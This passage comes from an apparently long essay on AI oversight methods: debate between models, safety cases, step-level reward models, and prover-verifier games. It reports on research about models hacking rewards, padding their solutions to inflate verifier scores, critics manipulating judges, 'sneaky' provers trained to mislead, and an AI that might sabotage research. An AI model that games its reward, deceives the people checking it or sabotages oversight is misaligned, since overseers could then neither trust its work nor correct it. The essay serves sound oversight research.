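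Michael and colleagues acknowledge most of these differences. They add that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have worked. The judges also began with no opinion about the answers, unlike people who read about a drug they already believe in.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* studied debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, a setting closer to real expertise. Judges who were highly confident after a debate were right more often than less confident ones. But ten topics is a small sample, and judges' confidence may be a less reliable guide to accuracy in longer debates.

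### Debates between models

Most recent experiments use model judges, and their results depend on how good the judge is. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and mathematics, and found that it beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. It worked, for example, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the debater and the slightly older Opus 4.5 as the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best when the skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system was held fixed. All four games became less reliable as the overseen system grew stronger.

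In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models through debates in which one copy of a Gemini model solved mathematics problems, another copy criticised the solutions, and a weaker Gemini model judged whether the answers were right. Without the critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores rose while its accuracy fell. With the critic, its accuracy reached 74.7 percent and stayed near that level, compared with a best result of 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent from training on the true answers.

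So a critic can help a judge who is weaker than both debaters. But the critic had to stay within 150 words. In earlier trials without a limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Even with the limit, it didn't stick to real flaws. In a summary of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe critics that wrote in capital letters and told the judge that a solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". An overseer who wants to keep the correct steps can't assume that every step the critic attacks is wrong.

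These debates had one critique and at most one reply, so they didn't test recursion. The judge also ruled only on the final answer, so a critic could win by objecting to the wrong step.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) made what they describe as the first attempt to train models in prover-estimator debate. They used the same collection of reading questions as Michael and colleagues and small Llama models, mostly with one billion parameters. The models hardly learned. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero, and the prover's sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

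Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into behaviour that this kind of training can teach. They may be right, but their evidence is weak. Training barely changed the prover, and the models were tiny by current standards and made poor arguments from the start. The debates were also short, and Guan and Hou say they didn't test obfuscation.

None of these experiments used long arguments whose flaw neither side could locate. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscation, and the newer experiments haven't fixed this. A better test would use long arguments with hidden flaws and equally long sound ones, and measure how many of each the judge accepts.

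### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company would train the system through debate, and the safety case needs a reason to think that this training makes the system's answers true.

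Buhl and colleagues start from an imaginary debate that follows every branch, with a judge ruling on every final claim. It would be impractical to run, but it would presumably get most answers right. A real debate follows a single branch. The full debate would expose the flaw in an obfuscated argument and the single branch probably would not, so the real debate will give the same answer only if obfuscated arguments are not a winning strategy. Training will also leave the debaters slightly imperfect, so the reasoning needs a stability assumption, which is that small errors don't change the result. They weren't yet sure how to support this assumption, and they left the space for its evidence blank.

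They argue that if stability fails, prover-estimator debate becomes less useful but not less safe, because it would give no answer, rather than a false one, to questions that have only unstable arguments. This seems right if the estimator is good enough. But an overseer who gets no answer to most research questions will be tempted to use a less careful method, so it matters a great deal how many important questions have stable arguments.

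Some misleading arguments could pass even the full imaginary debate. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a term whose meaning changes between sub-claims, like "recovered" in one version of the drug report. Barnes and Christiano's format deals with this through cross-examination, which prover-estimator debate lacks. The opponent questions a saved copy of the debater who made the earlier statement. The copy has no information about which branch the debate later followed, so it can't adjust its definition to fit that branch.

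The same problem arises with the research papers that the system would write. The plan includes debates on questions such as whether a paper contains untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues accept that a paper whose claims are all true but subtly misleading might pass. The plan also includes debates about the system's individual actions while it prepares the paper, but they expect these to reduce the risk only somewhat. Adding the meta-debate question, whether the paper's claims support its conclusion, would at least give an opponent something to dispute.

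## What happens when a model is trained to earn credit for steps?

A verifier that grades existing solutions has to handle only the mistakes that solvers happen to make. If a developer uses its grades as a reward, training makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well, including anything the grading scheme overrates.

Even perfectly accurate marks can make a bad reward. Suppose each correct step earns one point and each wrong step loses one. A sound solution with five steps earns 5. A failed solution with three wrong steps and twelve trivial correct ones, such as copying numbers from the question, earns 9. An overseer who reads both can tell which is better, but a training algorithm uses only the totals, so it pushes the model towards the failed one.

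### Padding

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) first trained a small Qwen model with a reward for right answers alone, which raised its accuracy on competition problems from 24.9 to 30.6 percent. When they added a verifier's scores for all the steps to the reward, accuracy was only 11.2 percent after one pass through the training problems, and it fell further with longer training.

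The solutions had filled up with steps that contributed nothing. One of them, about the tenth term of a number sequence, began with "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the verifier scored at 0.98 and 0.97. Later steps were single words or an emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20, but each still added to the total. That total reached 146, while a right answer was worth 5 in the main experiments.

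Dividing the total by the number of steps still lets a model raise its score by padding. The failed solution with fifteen steps averages 0.6, against 1 for the sound one, but adding twenty trivial correct steps would raise its average to 0.83. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, added the average step score to the reward for a right answer, and their models' solutions became long and repetitive. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored 47.3 percent across five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 49.9 percent when only the answer was rewarded. The drop was larger for a small Llama model, which scored 15.7 percent compared with 23.6.

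In their survey, Liu and colleagues find the same pattern more widely. Step scores often help choose among finished solutions, but in reinforcement learning, rewarding the outcome can work better.

### Scores that change when correctness doesn't

A developer can look for such weaknesses before training anything. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, edited 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged. They added steps that restated earlier ones, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted words such as "clearly". Then they counted how often a verifier's score for the solution rose by more than a tenth:

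| Verifier | Restatements added | Steps reordered | Confident words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |

A fifth verifier, from RLHFlow, hardly reacted to the edits, but its scores were only weakly related to correctness in the first place.

For a verifier that averages its step scores, the effect of restatements is simple arithmetic. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar{r}$, and someone adds $m$ restatements with an average score of $\bar{r}_{\text{new}}$, the average changes by

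$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar{r}_{\text{new}} - \bar{r})$$

Padding therefore raises a solution's average score whenever the restatements score higher on average than the original steps did. Adding five restatements that each score 0.9 would lift a five-step solution's average from 0.6 to 0.75. Solutions with bad steps gain the most, because the restatements dilute those steps' low scores.

Higher scores do little harm if they rise equally for sound and flawed solutions, so the correlation between scores and correctness matters more. Restatements lowered this correlation from 0.434 to 0.345 for the Qwen verifier, and reordering lowered it from 0.381 to 0.229 for Math-Shepherd. Part of the second drop may have occurred because reordering made some solutions incoherent. People who checked a sample judged that 11 percent of the reordered solutions no longer made sense. The researchers removed the failures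 they found, but people had checked only 500 edited solutions, so others may remain.

Ye and colleagues used the same Qwen verifier, and its high scores for restatements fit the repetition that their models learned.

Simple defences didn't help much. The best one took the lower of the verifier's score and a small language model's score. Given an edited and an unedited solution, it would rank the edited one more suspicious about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Shihab and colleagues didn't train any models, and their edits followed fixed templates. A model in training tries far more variations, so it could probably find worse weaknesses.

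### Rewards that padding can't raise

Gao and colleagues proposed two changes to the reward. The first, which they call Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score $r_k$ and never pays more than zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A good step then costs nothing, a bad one costs something, and an extra step can't earn anything. The second, Delta, pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step:

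$$r'_k = r_k - r_{k+1}$$

The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets none, since the reward for the answer covers it. When the algorithm adds up the step rewards, all the scores cancel except that of the first step, however long the solution is. The two changes together stopped the damage, but the step scores then added little. The small Qwen model reached 31.4 percent, compared with 30.6 percent from rewarding answers alone. The strongest model tested went from 83.3 percent before training to 83.4 percent after it.

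Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, turned the weakest-link rule into a reward. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

They illustrate the difference with a wrong solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three of its nine steps are only preliminary thoughts about the problem. Four later steps have negative scores, the worst being −0.70, but the nine scores add up to 2.54. A reward that sums the scores therefore makes the opening thoughts more likely and the faulty working less likely, and a model can end up thinking about problems without solving them. If the reward uses the minimum score instead, every step up to the worst one gets −0.70.

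Cheng and colleagues tested both rewards on a Qwen mathematics model, using a verifier they had trained on PRM800K. With the sum, training collapsed after 25 updates, and by update 80 the model's average accuracy on five problem sets had fallen from 39.5 percent to around 30 percent. With the minimum, it reached 48.3 percent, the same as with a reward for right answers. (The published average for the minimum is 49.3, but the five scores behind it average 48.3.) On one of the sets, the model trained with the minimum matched the answer-trained model's accuracy in about 30 percent as many updates.

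But around update 270, the model trained on the minimum began to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. This happened in every run that used step scores alone. The verifier scores each step without access to later steps, and a polite opening contains no error. Giving the training software the right answers to a tenth of the problems prevented such responses and raised the average to 53.3 percent, although nine-tenths of that gain came from one small set of competition problems.

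Checking for right answers doesn't guarantee good solutions either. When the researchers doubled the weight of the step scores in another mixed run, the model began to give right answers followed by endless repetition. A program that checks only answers accepts such solutions, and training collapsed within five updates.

Using the minimum also does little to reward correct steps in a failed solution. Steps before the worst step get the same penalty as the error, and steps after it get nothing.

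Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, took a different approach and paid for improvement. Their method uses a second model, the prover, and estimates the prover's chance $Q_k$ of reaching the right answer after step $k$. Along with the reward for the answer, the step earns a multiple of

$$A_k = Q_k - Q_{k-1}$$

Restating the question doesn't change the prover's chance of success, so the model gets no reward for it, however often it does this. Rewarding $Q_k$ itself would reward every restatement. When Setlur and colleagues tried that with a strong prover, the models learned only to rephrase the question.

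The prover also has to be the right strength. Suppose a step raises a model's own chance of success from 20 to 40 percent. If a prover gets four attempts and needs only one to succeed, its chance rises from 59 to 87 percent, so the step earns 0.28. A prover with 32 attempts already has a 99.9 percent chance before the step, so the step earns almost nothing. Using the model as its own prover doesn't help, because ordinary training on outcomes already makes the same comparison.

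In training runs with two of Google's Gemma models, rewarding progress raised accuracy by more than 7 points over training on outcome scores alone, and matched the accuracy of outcome training with about a sixth of the data. The smaller model was the better prover for both. These gains are much larger than those Gao and colleagues got.

But like other scores based on a model's chance of success, progress doesn't show whether a step is true. Setlur and colleagues say that step rewards should help a model reach right answers, and that it may need trivial or even incorrect steps to do so.

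The table below shows how these rules treat the sound five-step solution and the failed fifteen-step one. In the last column, the failed solution has twenty more trivial correct steps.

| Reward for the steps | Sound solution | Failed solution | Failed solution, padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 9 | 29 |
| Average | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Clip (threshold 1) | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Delta | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimum | 1 | −1 | −1 |
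| Total progress | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The Delta row assumes that both solutions open with a correct step. The progress row assumes that the prover starts with an even chance and that the last step settles the answer. Delta gives all three solutions the same total, so only the reward for the answer separates them. None of the rules based on correctness marks would catch the drug report if the verifier passed its last line.

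### Using marks only to choose training examples

Ye and colleagues kept the step scores out of the reward altogether. In their method, PROF, the model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers. A verifier then scores the steps, and PROF computes how well the two judgements agree:

$$c_i = \Big(\frac{1}{H_i}\sum_{h=1}^{H_i} r_i^h - \lambda\, p_i\Big)\, o_i$$

For solution $i$, $r_i^h$ is the score of step $h$ and $H_i$ is the number of steps. The outcome $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The penalty $\lambda$ applies ($p_i = 1$) only if the solution has one step or too many steps. PROF discards solutions with right answers but poorly scored steps, and one version also discards those with wrong answers but well-scored steps. The model then trains on the remaining solutions and is rewarded only for the answer.

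Padding can still make a solution more likely to stay in the training set by raising its average. But it can't increase the reward, and the length penalty limits padding. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 51.7 percent with PROF, 49.9 percent with answers alone, and 47.3 percent with the blended reward.

The evidence that PROF improves the reasoning itself is weaker. One solution it is meant to discard says, correctly, that two weighings are enough to find a counterfeit coin, but it starts by weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams. A Claude model found flaws like this in 26 percent of the untrained model's right answers. Discarding the lowest-scoring half removed 66 percent of the flawed ones, compared with about 50 percent if half had been discarded at random.

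After training, Claude found flaws in 6 percent of right answers with PROF and 8 percent without it. Training on answers alone therefore seems to have removed most of the flawed reasoning, although the problems before and after training may not have been comparable.

PROF also gives no credit to correct steps in failed solutions. The version that discards failed solutions whose steps score well at least avoids penalizing many of those correct steps.

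### Rubrics that name the pitfalls

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to credit and penalise individual steps. They first had a judge mark every step in 1,000 solutions by a Qwen model. In solutions with right answers, 18 percent of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, half the steps were correct. A single reward for the whole solution credits those wrong steps and penalises those correct ones.

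Their remedy is a rubric for each problem. GPT-5 writes several solutions, compares those that reached the right answer with those that didn't, and lists three types of item. "Suggest" items describe good standard practice, "bonus" items describe valuable extras such as a cross-check, and "pitfall" items describe known mistakes. During training, a judge model decides which items apply to a solution and assigns each to a step. An item of type $\tau$ is worth

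$$\delta = \frac{R_\tau}{N_\tau}$$

where $N_\tau$ is the number of items of that type and $R_\tau$ is a fixed budget, set at 0.8 for suggestions, −1 for pitfalls and 1 for bonuses. With four suggestions and two pitfalls, each suggestion earns 0.2 and each pitfall costs 0.5. Repeating a good step earns nothing more, because each item counts once.

The training software compares each step's total with the totals for the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem, then adds the result to the reward for the answer. Without that comparison, the model's solutions shrank to a single step.

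A rubric for the drug report could list "compares overall recovery rates without checking how ill each group was" as a pitfall. This would penalize the conclusion but not the accurate counts, which is close to what an overseer wants, but it works only for pitfalls that the rubric's author has thought of.

A Qwen model trained with step rubrics averaged 72.5 percent on six sets of mathematics problems. It averaged 69.0 percent when the rubric gave one score for the whole solution, and 67.3 percent when training used answers alone. The share of solutions with a right answer and no faulty step rose from 34.5 percent (10 of 29) with the single rubric score to 46.7 percent (14 of 30) with step rubrics, but these samples are small.

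Xie and colleagues also blame the single score for endless self-correction. By their measure, the model looped in 57 percent of solutions before training, so the single score can't have created the problem. The rate fell to 48 percent after training with the single score and 27 percent with step rubrics. But the single score did raise the average number of self-correcting phrases per solution from 0.9 to 25.4. With step rubrics the average was still 14.8, which looks like another form of padding.

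Xie and colleagues say that no solution can inflate its overall reward by gaming the rubric. That claim seems too strong, because their formula still adds the rubric score to each step, so anything the judge overrates will still earn extra reward.

### Training a model to be checkable

A developer can also reward solutions for being easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school problems without this reward, rewarding only right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

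The researchers then had the model play two roles against a much smaller verifier. As the helpful prover it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and as the sneaky prover it had to write incorrect ones that the verifier would accept. If $V'$ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average for its batch, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} a\,V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

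Here $a$ is 1 if the solution's correctness matches the prover's role and −1 if it doesn't. A sneaky prover therefore loses points for a convincing solution if it is correct. In each new round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones.

The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose from round to round while the lowest rating stayed very low. The model was learning to write mostly sound solutions with one localised flaw, such as an equation that doesn't match the question. A judge who averaged the ratings would find these solutions increasingly convincing.

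The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge in the same 45 seconds. By the last round they were about as easy to judge as the starting model's, and far more of them were correct. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained on answers alone, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The training therefore seems to produce both a model that is easier to check and one that is good at misleading people.

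The game needs problems with known answers, and the researchers tried it only on easy ones. Training was unstable when the verifier was 10,000 times smaller than the prover, and a verifier of equal size didn't become harder to fool. People judged whole solutions, so the experiment doesn't show whether they got better at finding a faulty step.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the tax might shrink if one model solved the problem by whatever method worked best and a second turned the result into a proof that people can check. That proof could be enough to verify the answer, but it would reveal little about how the first model found it. Overseers can credit only the reasoning that a model writes down, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.
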